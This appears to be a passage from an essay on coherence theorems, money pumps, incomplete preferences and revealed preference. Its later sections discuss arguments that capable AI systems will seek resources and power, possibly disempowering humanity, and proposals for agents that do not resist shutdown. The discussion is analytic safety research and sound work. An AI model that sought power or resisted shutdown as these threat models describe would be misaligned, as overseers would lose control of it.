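Armendt gives two answers. The first is that dollars leave out part of what is at stake, such as the walk home, so we should state the payoffs in amounts of value instead. The second concerns a man who still refuses the pair after this correction because he minds a double loss more than twice as much as a single one. He should also refuse to risk $2 to win $12 on a five, so he rejects the earlier assumption that the odds he accepts don't depend on the size of the stakes. Armendt concludes that the usual reasons for doubting that values add are also reasons for doubting this assumption. He doesn't claim to have proved that values add, and he admits that his second answer doesn't cover the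 opposite case, in which someone would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones combined.

These answers suit Armendt's purpose better than they suit the resource argument. He uses the Dutch book to dramatize a flaw in someone's beliefs, and he denies that people with the flaw are bound to suffer for it. But according to the resource argument, they will lose something. We also can't restate the argument in amounts of value instead of dollars, because we would need to know the agent's utilities to tell whether it had lost anything, and those utilities are what we hoped to infer from its spending. So the argument has to use dollars and be limited to small trades, which de Finetti's additivity also required. How small the trades must be depends on the agent's circumstances, since the man would happily take both bets if he had $200 in his pocket.

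### Which units, and what the agent spends them on

Alice's trades from eight apples down to five were a waste only because all apples were the same to her. If the five she ended with were a variety she likes much better, she may have done well. Yudkowsky allows for this by letting an agent say which apples it prefers before anyone checks it for waste. But every distinction divides one resource into two, and with enough distinctions there is no longer a total that a trader can run down. People draw such distinctions even with money. A family may keep savings for a holiday while paying interest on an expensive loan. An observer who treats all dollars alike will conclude that the family is wasting the interest, but if holiday dollars are a different good to the family, the interest is the price of keeping them.

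The agent must also have no preferences about how it spends the resource. In Dutch books, this means a bet matters only for its payoff. Armendt accepts that real bets often matter for other reasons, and that actions such as bringing up a child can have value in themselves. He defends the assumption as part of a simplified model. Someone may refuse, at any odds, to bet on a friend's death and still have consistent beliefs about it.

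We can try to repair the argument by counting how the agent spends the resource as part of the outcome. But if we do this every time an agent seems to waste something, we end up with Shah's construction, in which nothing counts as waste. An observer therefore has to decide in advance which ways of spending matter to the agent, and can't learn this from its trades alone.

The worth of the resource must also stay the same whatever the agent trades it for. Suppose an agent rents time on a processor and finishes one job an hour. Someone offers to rewrite its program so that it finishes two an hour. If the agent has 10 hours left, it will give up to 5 of them for the rewrite, since it can then finish the same 10 jobs in the other 5. If it has 100 hours left, it will give up to 50. The rewrite has no fixed value in hours, because it changes what an hour is worth. The farmer whose crop fails in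 a dry summer had the same problem with dollars.

### Small units

Wentworth's method infers a preference from a payment, so it misses any preference too weak to be worth the smallest payment. A diner may always choose chicken over steak but not pay even a penny to change his order. With a coarser resource, the method can miss serious inconsistencies. Suppose an agent would pay up to 90 cents for each of three steps round a loop, but the only money is dollar coins. The agent refuses every step at a dollar, so nobody can collect any of the $2.70 it would pay in total. In general, the method can miss nearly one coin's worth of inconsistency for each trade in a loop.

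A trader could instead charge the agent a 90% chance of losing a dollar. This works only if the agent treats that risk as equivalent to losing 90 cents, and how agents value chances is one of the things the argument is meant to establish. For some goods, even this workaround is unavailable. For example, a citizen with one vote can show which candidate she prefers, but not how much more she cares about this election than the last one.

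### Does everything want resources?

Shah objected to an argument that he said he used to hear often. According to this argument, a superintelligent system will be rational and so will satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It will therefore maximize some utility function and pursue the subgoals that serve almost any goal, with disastrous results for people. The argument doesn't include a resource that the system wants more of and doesn't mind how it spends. Shah said that presentations which assumed such a resource without arguing for it had misled him too.

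Wentworth replied that limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium such as *E. coli* has to use energy efficiently, and he expects coherence theorems to imply substantial claims about one swimming in search of food. If those claims turned out to be wrong, we would learn something about the bacterium, the selection pressures on it, or how to improve the theorems.

Shah largely granted this. He said that it is often easy to see what counts as a limited resource for a particular system, and that the theorems then have content. He objected to arguing from "this system is intelligent" to a conclusion about risk without further details. Wentworth accepted this as a fair answer, but still thought that Shah's essay had left many people believing that coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

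More sugar is better for the bacterium because cells use sugar to grow and divide. Glucose molecules are interchangeable, tiny and easy to add up. We know these facts from biology and chemistry, not from theorems about choice.

For systems that nobody has studied so closely, Wentworth relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that money and energy are useful for almost any goal. This is a reasonable defense of the resource assumption, but it limits what anyone can then prove. Suppose someone argues that a capable AI system will be coherent, that coherent systems maximize utility, and that utility maximizers want resources. If they measure the system's losses in money when arguing for coherence, they have already assumed that the system would rather have money than not, and can't then claim to have proved it.

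Wentworth's reply avoids this circle because its explanation of why agents want resources doesn't depend on coherence. Energy helps to bring about most outcomes, whether or not an agent's prices are consistent. Coherence then adds the claim that the agent's trades fit a consistent set of prices. So he can defend using the coherence theorems, but the case that AI systems will want resources has to rest on instrumental convergence alone. He says that the argument for instrumental convergence isn't part of the theorems and that some of its steps are far from trivial.

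The argument becomes circular again if we use coherence to show that a system has goals at all. Instrumental convergence is a claim about systems that have goals, so we can't assume it for a system that may have none. A robot that only twitches, for example, has no use for money. Instrumental convergence also depends on the kind of goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who has proved theorems about when most goals favor gaining power, finds no instrumental convergence among goals about complete histories of actions and observations. If we know only that an agent is coherent over such histories, we can predict nothing about its behavior.

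Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting AI systems to seek power, and to disempower humanity in doing so, needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that none of the leading defenses establishes a version strong enough. The resource argument requires only that the agent prefer more of some good to less, other things being equal. That is true of someone who would pick up a coin from the pavement but would never steal one. Even if Thorstad is right, the theorems can still apply to such an agent. His objection matters more for anyone who wants to argue from consistent prices to a struggle for control.

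### Coherence without a resource

We can also avoid the circle by not using a resource at all. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* describes a deterministic world in which an agent moves through a series of states by choosing among those it can reach next. The agent makes no trades, faces no adversary, and cares only about the final state.

Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in state A, it ends in A although it could have reached B, so the policy is optimal only if A is at least as good as B. Likewise, if it starts in B, B must be at least as good as A. This holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if the agent doesn't care which state it ends in.

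The theorem generalizes this. If a policy leads to different final states on two occasions when both were available, it can be the best one for a goal only if the two states have equal value. If a chain of such reversals connects all the final states, the policy can't be the best one for any goal except total indifference. Otherwise, some ranking of the final states does fit the policy. This doesn't rule out a goal for a real rock, because a rock can't go anywhere and the theorem covers only choices among states that the agent could have reached. The proof doesn't extend to an agent that is unsure which state it is in, which is one reason for the word "toy".

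*Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains why such conditions don't depend on the goal. As an illustration, a player might hold a whole number from 0 to 99 and have ten turns to change it. On each turn she chooses one of four moves: add 2; subtract 1; double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone; or halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. The rules assign a score to each final number, and she keeps a table of the best score she can reach from each number on each turn. From 23 on turn 5 she can move to 25, 22, 23 or 70, so her entry for 23 on turn 5 must equal the highest of the turn 6 entries for those four numbers, whatever scores the rules assign.

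An observer could check this without knowing the player's goal or finding anything she wants more of. If the entries break the rule, choices based on them won't reliably maximize any score for final numbers. The observer does have to know what moves are possible and assume that nothing before the end matters to her. If she could also score points along the way, every table would fit some scoring rule.

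This replaces an assumption about a resource with one about the agent's goals, and in some ways the new assumption is more demanding. A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honor and integrity along the way. Bob is not much like a rock, but he cares about more than how things end. In the resource version, he would have preferences about how he spends his money, and so would fail the same condition in a different form.

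### Finding a resource in a world of physics

People can name resources in their own world because they already know who trades what. Wentworth asks what program could find the resources in a simulated world with strange physics, where we lack that knowledge. He calls this the measuring-stick problem. A solution that didn't assume agents from the start would let us use coherence to detect them, because we could search the simulation for systems that spend the resources consistently.

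Familiar examples of resources aren't much help. Turner notes that money is useless to someone alone at Alpha Centauri, though time left to live is still useful, and he suggests calling such things "locally resources". Under one proposed definition, a resource is anything that serves several goals and that the agent can't use for two of them at once. This fits dollars and fuel, but it depends on what the goals are, so we can't use it to find agents whose goals we don't know.

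Wentworth sketches an answer in *Distributed Decisions*. He imagines a company with a cashier in upstate New York and an assembly line in Shenzhen. The cashier can ignore nearly everything that happens at station 13 on the line. But if the station's cost rises by ten cents per item, she will have to charge customers about ten cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the stores will have 10,000 fewer to sell. Many local decisions therefore depend on one another only through a few totals. Wentworth proposes that these totals, the dollars and the items, are the resources.

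Similarly, players in a strategy game can build or destroy any particular building, but over a long game the amount of each resource everyone has matters most. Anyone who wants to control something distant has to do so through those few quantities. Wentworth hopes to derive these quantities from the physics of a world, because he thinks that in general only a small summary of what happens in one place matters far away. Coherence then applies to each local decision-maker. The company's marketing department should act as if it had a utility function over advertisements, since otherwise it could run the same advertisements for less money.

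Not every summary is a resource. The walls of the store and the factory are both made of concrete, so studying one tells you something about the other, but nobody can spend that information. One commenter pointed out that a summary that survives unchanged over long distances doesn't seem to get used up, whereas a resource should. The commenter wondered whether trade answers this, since the money a buyer spends still exists in the seller's hands. Wentworth replied that he shared most of these confusions, and thought that resources must meet some condition to do with control or ownership as well as the condition that amounts add.

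This proposal helps most with two of the six properties. A total need not record which dollar came from which store, so its units are interchangeable, and Wentworth argues separately that summaries of this kind can take the form of sums. But a company's carbon emissions are also a sum over many local decisions, and the company may want fewer of them. Whether more is better and whether the agent cares how it spends the resource both depend on what the agent wants, so a description of the world's structure can't settle either question unless it also describes the agent.

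### Money, compute, tokens and time

Several goods might serve as a resource for an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. Time is the least suitable. An agent can't store an hour or give it to another agent, and an hour before a deadline isn't interchangeable with an hour after it. The times that tasks take add up only if the agent does them one after another. If it can run two copies of itself, it can finish two one-hour jobs in an hour. A model that stops running between requests may lose nothing when a day goes by.

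Companies buy and sell compute, the use of processors to train or run AI systems. But a thousand processors for one hour can't always replace one processor for a thousand hours, even though the total is the same. A calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before can't use a thousand processors at once, and a customer who wants an answer today can't wait a thousand hours. The value of compute also depends on what the agent uses it for, as the example of the rewritten program showed.

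Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They are very small units, and an observer can count them exactly. They are interchangeable only within one model, since a token from a large model isn't equivalent to one from a small model. An agent with an allowance for a single task usually can't keep the tokens it doesn't use, so once it has enough to finish, more are no better, as with the traveler and his coins. If its developers trained it to explain its reasoning at length, it will use more tokens than the answer requires, and whether this is waste depends on whether the explanation counts as part of the outcome.

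Money is easily the most additive, interchangeable and divisible of the four, but the agent may not want it. An agent that books flights for a customer spends the customer's money, and if it finds a ticket for $40 less, the customer keeps the $40. Whether the agent prefers the cheaper ticket depends on its training and instructions, so the money may be a resource for the customer but not for the agent.

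Even an agent that tries to save money may care how it does so. Suppose it needs a dataset, which one seller offers for $500 and another offers as a stolen copy for $50. If the agent pays $500, an observer who describes the outcome as "has the data" would conclude that the agent wasted $450, while one who describes it as "has the data lawfully" would find no waste. To choose between these descriptions, an observer would have to find out whether the agent would still pay more if the cheaper copy were also lawful.

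## Agents that waste nothing and still have no single utility function

An agent can trade in a good that has all six properties, never lose any of it for nothing, and still have no single price for each change. Suppose Ada and Ben run a village hall out of a shared fund, and either can veto a decision. Each values a dollar in the fund at a dollar. Painting the white hall blue is worth $5 to Ada and $1 to Ben. They will pay up to $1 for it, because Ben vetoes any higher price. Once the hall is blue, they won't turn it white again for less than $5, because Ada would veto it.

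In the notation of the cycle theorem, the most this committee will pay to move from x to y is

w(x, y) = the smallest value of u(y) − u(x) among the members,

where u is a member's own value in dollars for each outcome. Nobody can drain the committee, because round any loop its payments total at most Ada's gains, and Ada's gains sum to zero.

The reverse is nearly true. If an agent's prices have no profitable loop, and it never refuses a direct trade at a price it would pay by going in steps, we can build a committee that trades exactly as it does. The committee has one member for each outcome S, who values each outcome y at the most a trader could collect by leading the agent from S to y. The proof of the cycle theorem showed that these values form a potential, so no member vetoes a price the agent would accept. The member for x values the move from x to y at exactly the agent's limit, and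 so vetoes any higher price.

A committee of only a few members can often reproduce an agent's trades. One earlier agent paid 3 to go from A to B and 2 to go from B to C, and asked 7 to return from C to A. It trades like a committee of two in which one member values A, B and C at 0, 3 and 5, and the other values them at 0, 5 and 7.

Like any agent with a price gap, the committee can miss gains when it considers one offer at a time. Suppose an apprentice painter offers to paint the hall blue for $3, and then to pay the committee $4 for the practice of painting it white again. Ada and Ben would refuse either offer alone. If they know about both, they accept both, which leaves the hall as it was and the fund a dollar richer. The committee needs foresight to gain the dollar, but Ada and Ben don't need to agree on what a blue hall is worth.

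### Choices that a small bonus does not settle

Now suppose the only painter in the village charges $3. Ada wants to hire him and Ben doesn't, so the hall stays white. If the painter cuts his price to $2.50, the hall still stays white, although both members would rather pay $2.50 than $3. An agent that was indifferent between hiring him at $3 and leaving the hall white would hire him at $2.50, so this is an incomplete preference, like the one between the painting and the photograph album.

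No single utility function describes these choices. If having no preference meant having equal utility, a white hall would have the same utility as a blue one for $3 and a blue one for $2.50. The two blue options would then have equal utility, but both members prefer the cheaper one. The gap between $1 and $5 measures how incomplete the preference is, because at any price inside it, no small discount or surcharge settles whether to paint.

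Decision theorists describe such an agent with a set of utility functions. The agent prefers x to y when every function in the set gives x the higher number, and it has no preference when the functions disagree. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a theory of expected utility without completeness and showed that a single function can still agree with every preference the agent has, though it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves open. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, for gambles with known odds, a set of functions can match the agent's preferences exactly if those preferences satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms.

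Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, drops the completeness assumption for agents that form their own probabilities. A set of expected utilities then represents the agent's preferences, and the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world. At least one member of the set must split into a probability and a utility that is the same in every state. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, describe preferences more simply, with an upper and a lower utility for each option, much like a buying and a selling price. They show how to bound these utilities using data on a population's choices, and apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

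### Committees and markets

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a single agent as a committee. In its example, someone prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, likes both toppings together best, and will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. This person acts like two committee members who each have a veto, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms.

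Wentworth claims that, with finitely many outcomes, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles. One such committee has a member for each ranking of all the outcomes that respects the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers x to y, every member agrees. If it has no preference between them, some members rank x higher and others rank y higher, so the committee vetoes a trade in either direction. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them. It is two for the pizza example and one for an agent with an ordinary utility function.

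Committees can also describe agents whose choices depend on their past. Wentworth's example is a traveler who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent inconsistency by counting "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different outcomes. No trade leads from one to the other, so the traveler never has to compare them. Wentworth calls whatever causes the difference in preference hidden state, meaning something inside the agent that affects its choices but isn't part of the outcome an observer records.

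His main example of hidden state is the distribution of wealth in a market. Suppose Carla always spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and the rest on mushrooms, and Dev does the opposite. Together they own 36 peppers and 36 mushrooms, and they have traded until neither can gain from trading further. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Richer trader | Carla holds | Dev holds | Price of a pepper |
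|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 32 peppers, 24 mushrooms | 4 peppers, 12 mushrooms | 1½ mushrooms |
| Dev | 12 peppers, 4 mushrooms | 24 peppers, 32 mushrooms | ⅔ of a mushroom |

If a visitor offers one mushroom for one pepper, someone in the market will accept when Dev is richer, but no one will when Carla is richer. The market's total peppers and mushrooms are the same in both cases, so no utility function over those totals fits its choices.

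Still, a visitor can't leave the market with fewer peppers and no more mushrooms without making Carla or Dev worse off. If he could, returning the missing peppers to Carla would make her better off than she was at the start and leave Dev no worse off, with no more than the original totals. But the two had already traded until no such improvement was possible. The visitor can't take advantage of the two prices either, because moving the market from the first row to the second would require Carla to give up most of what she owns.

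#### When a market does act as one maximizer

In economics, a representative agent is a single maximizer whose choices would match those of a whole market. In 1953 Terence Gorman found the condition under which a market has one no matter how wealth is divided among its members. At any given prices, an extra dollar must change what people buy in the same way no matter who receives it. Carla and Dev fail this condition because she would spend two-thirds of the dollar on peppers and he would spend one-third.

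The simplest way to meet the condition is for everyone to value some resource linearly, so that an extra dollar is always worth the same and changes nobody's other purchases. Suppose Ada and Ben replace the shared fund with separate purses, and a blue hall is worth $5 to Ada and $1 to Ben. They will now pay up to $6 to have the hall painted blue. If the painter charges $3, Ada can pay $2.50 and Ben 50 cents. Once the hall is blue, they will ask $6 to change it back. Their buying and selling prices now match, and together they maximize the sum of their values.

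With the shared fund, Ada couldn't compensate Ben, because every dollar in it belonged to both of them. Separate purses help only while neither runs out of money and a dollar keeps its value to each of them. An individual had to meet the same condition to have a potential in dollars.

#### Preferences over who holds what

Nate Soares of MIRI objected that Wentworth had misdescribed the market's outcomes. He argued that nobody had claimed a group of traders must have preferences over total peppers and mushrooms. In his view, the group can have preferences over who holds what, which makes the distribution of wealth part of the outcome rather than hidden state.

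Wentworth replied that even then the market passes up sure gains. In an adapted version of the example they discussed, Carla would lose a pepper and Dev would gain two mushrooms in one trade, while Carla would gain three peppers and Dev would lose two mushrooms in another. Carla vetoes the first and Dev vetoes the second. Soares answered that capable traders would accept both, and Carla would then give Dev a pepper, leaving each with one more pepper than before.

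He thought they could do this even if they weren't allowed to pay each other. Suppose they know they will get one of two offers, with equal chances. One gives Carla a million dollars and costs Dev a dollar, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes any offer that costs him or her a dollar, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an even chance of gaining a million dollars or losing one dollar.

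Wentworth also pointed out that the traders can't simply maximize the sum of their utilities, because the scale of each trader's utility function is arbitrary. Soares accepted this and said the traders would also need to know what each of them considers fair. So their preferences alone do not determine which single maximizer the market becomes.

Wentworth partly conceded but noted that none of this would lead two organs of the body to trade energy with each other at special rates. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. He denied that this matters for AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous, which he expects to take such gains.

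### Contracts that close the gap

Soares persuaded Wentworth that his earlier claim was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it agrees in advance to complete those preferences.

In their example, John and David are choosing a pizza together. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They are offered a series of swaps, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they start with mushroom and no one offers a direct swap to pepperoni, they are stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

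Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If both give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Both are better off, because they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom.

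The same contract would be bad for David if the second situation came up three times as often as the first, because they would then have pepperoni three-quarters of the time instead of his favorite, anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing at the time of signing. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one-third. They still get anchovy three-quarters of the time, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other quarter, so both are again better off.

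According to Wentworth and Lorell, some contract of this kind exists whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. If no three options fit this pattern, then having no preference works like a tie, and a single utility function describes the agent. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent has a reason to replace them. They add that a middleman could charge for arranging the contracts, and they ask economists who think that real markets have no representative agent why they haven't profited this way.

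A reader replied that a search of the economics literature with a colleague had found no general proof that markets lack a utility function. The disagreement is partly about terms. The two prices are proof that Carla and Dev have no utility function over total peppers and mushrooms, but whether they could agree on a complete ranking of distributions is a separate question.

#### What the contract requires

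Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. The members consider only the next trade when they use their vetoes, but they think far ahead when they sign the contract. This makes more sense if something else, such as a designer, evolution or the process that trains an AI system, sets the preferences in advance. The members must also expect the same offers. If John thinks anchovy offers are common and David thinks they are rare, there may be no odds that both accept, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement.

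One reader imagined John and David on a desert island, where a boat may come that has room for only one of them. Neither would sign a contract under which only the other is rescued. The pizza contract works because each of them gives something up in one situation and gets something back in another, but whoever stayed on the island would die and get nothing back. Another reader noted that contracts cost money to write and that, by a well-known theorem in economics, people who hide what a deal is worth to them sometimes fail to make deals that would help both.

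### Rules that keep the gap

Thornley objected that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, which is to refuse every trade that some member dislikes. Under this rule, the owner of the painting never swaps it for the album, so he doesn't end up with a scratched version. But he also misses out on a restored version, which he likes better, if someone would have traded it for the album.

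Thornley's alternative compares whole series of trades. The agent rules out any series if another available one is at least as good according to every member and better according to at least one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. The owner of the painting can take the album if he knows he can exchange it for the restored painting. After that, he must either make the exchange or keep the album. He never has to settle for the unrestored painting. John and David would likewise accept anchovy if they knew they could later trade it for pepperoni.

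Thornley argues that an agent that doesn't know about the second trade has no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know that it missed anything. He compares it to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that turns out to have won. He concludes that incomplete preferences don't cause waste for an agent that looks ahead, and that an agent that doesn't look ahead has no reason to complete them. He acknowledges that a designer who looks ahead on the agent's behalf could complete its preferences. A designer could also prefer to leave them incomplete.

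#### Offers that may never come

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Wentworth thought that small decision trees, in which the agent sees every future offer, are a poor model of the world.

Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose a woman scores careers on love and money, giving love a weight of anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and money the rest. Accountancy scores 0 for love and 10 for money, or 11 with a raise. Music scores 10 for love and 0 for money. She can stay in accountancy or take a 90% chance of music and a 10% chance of accountancy with a raise.

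That path has an expected score of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. If love has a weight of 0.6, the path is worth 5.84 and staying is worth 4. If the weight is 0.4, the path is worth 4.26 and staying is worth 6. The two weights rank the options differently, so she may choose either without going against any of her preferences.

Another participant thought that staying was a mistake. If she leaves, she gets either a raise, which is better than what she has, or music, which she does not consider worse. Thornley answered that this standard leads in a circle. Suppose a coin decides what she gets in some cases, and consider four options:

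- music for certain;
- music with a dollar less on heads, accountancy with a dollar more on tails;
- accountancy for certain;
- accountancy with a dollar less on heads, music with a dollar more on tails.

Each option is better than the next if the coin lands one way and impossible to compare with it if the coin lands the other way, so by this standard each option beats the next. The last beats the first for the same reason. An agent that followed the standard would have the cyclic preferences that money pumps exploit.

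Being unable to compare outcomes doesn't make every choice acceptable. Suppose a coin decides which of two boxes holds the painting and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the box on the left. Whichever way the coin fell, the owner can't compare the boxes' contents. But the left box offers the same chances of painting and album as the right, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires preferring the left box. A committee whose members each maximize expected utility would choose it unanimously, since every member expects to be a dollar better off.

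#### Petersen's result

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), published two months after Wentworth and Lorell's argument, gives a more general version of Thornley's reply. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, which is the strict premise of the resource argument. Under his rule, the agent considers only plans that no other available plan beats, and among these it never picks one that was worse than another plan at an earlier stage. He proves that agents with incomplete preferences can follow this rule and be invulnerable, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

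The result holds for agents that plan in different ways. Some reconsider their plans at every step, and for them the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they intend to do after it. Others work backwards from predictions of their own later choices, and for them the proof doesn't need that assumption. For an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it, the result is easy to prove, since the agent picks an efficient plan at the start.

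Petersen also asks whether his rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Suppose a man picks the album over the painting, and only then learns that he can swap the album for the scratched painting. He has to refuse, or he would end up with something worse than the painting he turned down. He therefore now acts as if he preferred the album to the scratched painting. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into separate families, such as versions of the painting and versions of the album, the agent remains free to choose between the best of each family, however many choices it makes.

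This limit is less useful when there is money to trade. It assumes that the agent can compare any two options within a family but no two options from different families. Ada and Ben can't compare a white hall with a blue one for $3, but they prefer a white hall plus $3 to both. That third option would have to be in the same family as each of the others, so the two families would be one family. The limit suits goods that no amount of money can make comparable, and an agent that will trade everything for a resource at some price has no such goods. The proof that the agent wastes nothing doesn't depend on the assumption about families.

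#### Whether the gap appears in behavior

Wentworth raised a different objection to Petersen's result. Once the agent has chosen a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, so they may be incomplete only before it starts. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't show a preference. A man who picks the album over the painting today might pick the painting tomorrow, so we can't predict his next choice as we could if he preferred the album.

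The question bears on a problem in AI safety, which is how to build a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get itself switched off. Thornley hopes to solve it with incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to be switched off at any given time. Wentworth restated the requirement as a refusal to spend resources either to have the shutdown button pressed or to keep it from being pressed, whatever else the agent can buy. That requires a price gap that lasts after the agent picks a plan.

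Each of them is partly right. If the agent can choose among many plans and randomize between them, its options form a convex set, and any plan that wastes nothing maximizes some weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. Wentworth is right that in this case the agent acts from the start like a single maximizer, with weights that it picked arbitrarily. But when the agent has few plans to choose from, its choice may be consistent with many sets of weights or with none. And if it meets options it hadn't foreseen, its preferences don't require it to keep the same weights.

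Changing weights can be wasteful, though, as it was for Alice when her prices changed between her two years at the orchard. If she didn't expect the second year's choice, following Petersen's rule doesn't prevent the waste, because once she has taken 6 apples and 8 oranges in the first year, taking 8 apples and 6 oranges in the second is an efficient way to continue. Fixing any exchange rate before the first year would have prevented the waste without any foresight.

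The same is true of Ada and Ben. Suppose they vote on a hundred small proposals, one at a time. Half would bring Ada $5 and cost Ben $1, and the other half would do the reverse. If each vetoes the proposals that would cost them money, they reject everything. If they know all the proposals in advance, they accept them as a package, and each gains $200. If they don't know them in advance, they can still gain $200 each by agreeing to accept every proposal whose total value is positive. But Ben will agree to this only if he expects a reasonable share of the proposals to favor him. If ninety of them favored Ada, he would lose $40.

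So an agent with a fixed exchange rate can do without foresight when each choice leaves the later ones unchanged. This is the best argument for expecting agents to lose their price gaps. It applies to an agent that meets many small, unpredictable offers and cares only about the totals, and the agent or its designer must fix the rate in advance.

A committee that simply uses its vetoes needs no memory. Under Thornley's and Petersen's rules, the agent has to remember what it turned down, or it can end up with the scratched painting. A committee with a contract has to remember only the terms, but it must also keep to them after the situation changes, when one of its members may want the veto back.

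Both positions are easier to defend if we consider whether members can pay one another. If they can, and they value each extra dollar equally, they don't need to swap vetoes or toss coins, and the gap closes with each trade. If they can't, as with John and David on the island, the gap may last because nobody has anything to offer.

Thornley acknowledges an unsolved problem for his own position. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to protect that preference, since without it the agent might choose y. But if the agent has no preference between them, gaining one would only lead it to choose something it already considered acceptable. So an agent may not need to close a price gap, but it also has no obvious reason to keep one.

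### The bookmaker with private news

Wentworth gives another example of an agent that wastes nothing but has no fixed prices. A bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if a certain horse wins. In the morning his price is 40 cents. At noon a friend at the stables tells him privately how the horse is doing, and he changes his price to 60 cents if the news is good or 20 cents if it is bad.

Suppose a customer buys a ticket from a bookmaker for 40 cents in the morning and sells it back at noon for 60 cents. The bookmaker is back where he began, but 20 cents poorer. This isn't a money pump, because the customer couldn't have known which way the price would move, though it would look like one to anyone who saw only these trades. If good and bad news are equally likely, the bookmaker will gain 20 cents as often as he loses it.

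A bookmaker whose prices move can still be exploited. If his morning price were 35 cents and his noon price averaged 40, someone who bought a ticket every morning and sold it at noon would gain 5 cents a day on average, without knowing anything about the horses. To prevent this, his current price must equal the average of his possible later prices, weighted by how likely they are. This is a condition on how his prices change, and the theorems about fixed prices don't include it.

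Wentworth also doubts that the usual arguments settle how the bookmaker should respond to news. They fix what he should charge today for a ticket that he will refund unless the news is good, but they don't obviously require him to charge the same amount for an ordinary ticket once the good news has arrived. There is a Dutch book argument that he must, but it requires a customer who knows in advance how he will change his prices and who learns the news at the same time as the bookmaker, so it doesn't apply if he gets the news privately.

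An observer therefore can't tell from the trades alone whether the bookmaker is inconsistent or well informed. He would have lost the same 20 cents if he had changed his price on a whim. To find out, the observer would have to learn what the bookmaker knew at noon, or watch him long enough to see whether his later prices predict the winners better than his earlier ones.

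## Measuring waste in the choices of people and language models

The cycle theorem assumes that an observer knows what an agent would pay for every change. For a real shopper, the observer usually has only a record of purchases and of all the prices at the time. In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat worked out exactly when such a record fits a utility function. His theorem makes it possible to test the resource argument on purchase data.

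### A test for receipts

Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 oranges. The next week apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and he spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. In the first week, the second basket would have cost only $8. He could have bought it and spent the other $2 on more fruit, so if he always wants more fruit, he must like the first basket better. In the second week, the first basket would have cost only $8, so he must like the second basket better. No utility function can rank each basket above the other.

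A purchase reveals a preference for the basket the shopper bought over any basket that would have cost no more. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less. By Afriat's theorem, a record of purchases fits a shopper who maximizes a continuous and increasing utility function exactly when the record contains no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to Paul Samuelson, who proposed a condition on pairs of purchases in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker, who extended it to longer chains in 1950.

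One half of the theorem is easy, because utility can't rise somewhere on a cycle and never fall. For the other half, let C(k, l) be what basket l would have cost at the prices of purchase k. If GARP holds, we can find a utility u(k) and a positive multiplier λ(k) for each purchase such that, for every k and l,

u(l) ≤ u(k) + λ(k) × [C(k, l) − C(k, k)].

The multiplier is the shadow price of the shopper's money, in utility, at the time of the purchase.

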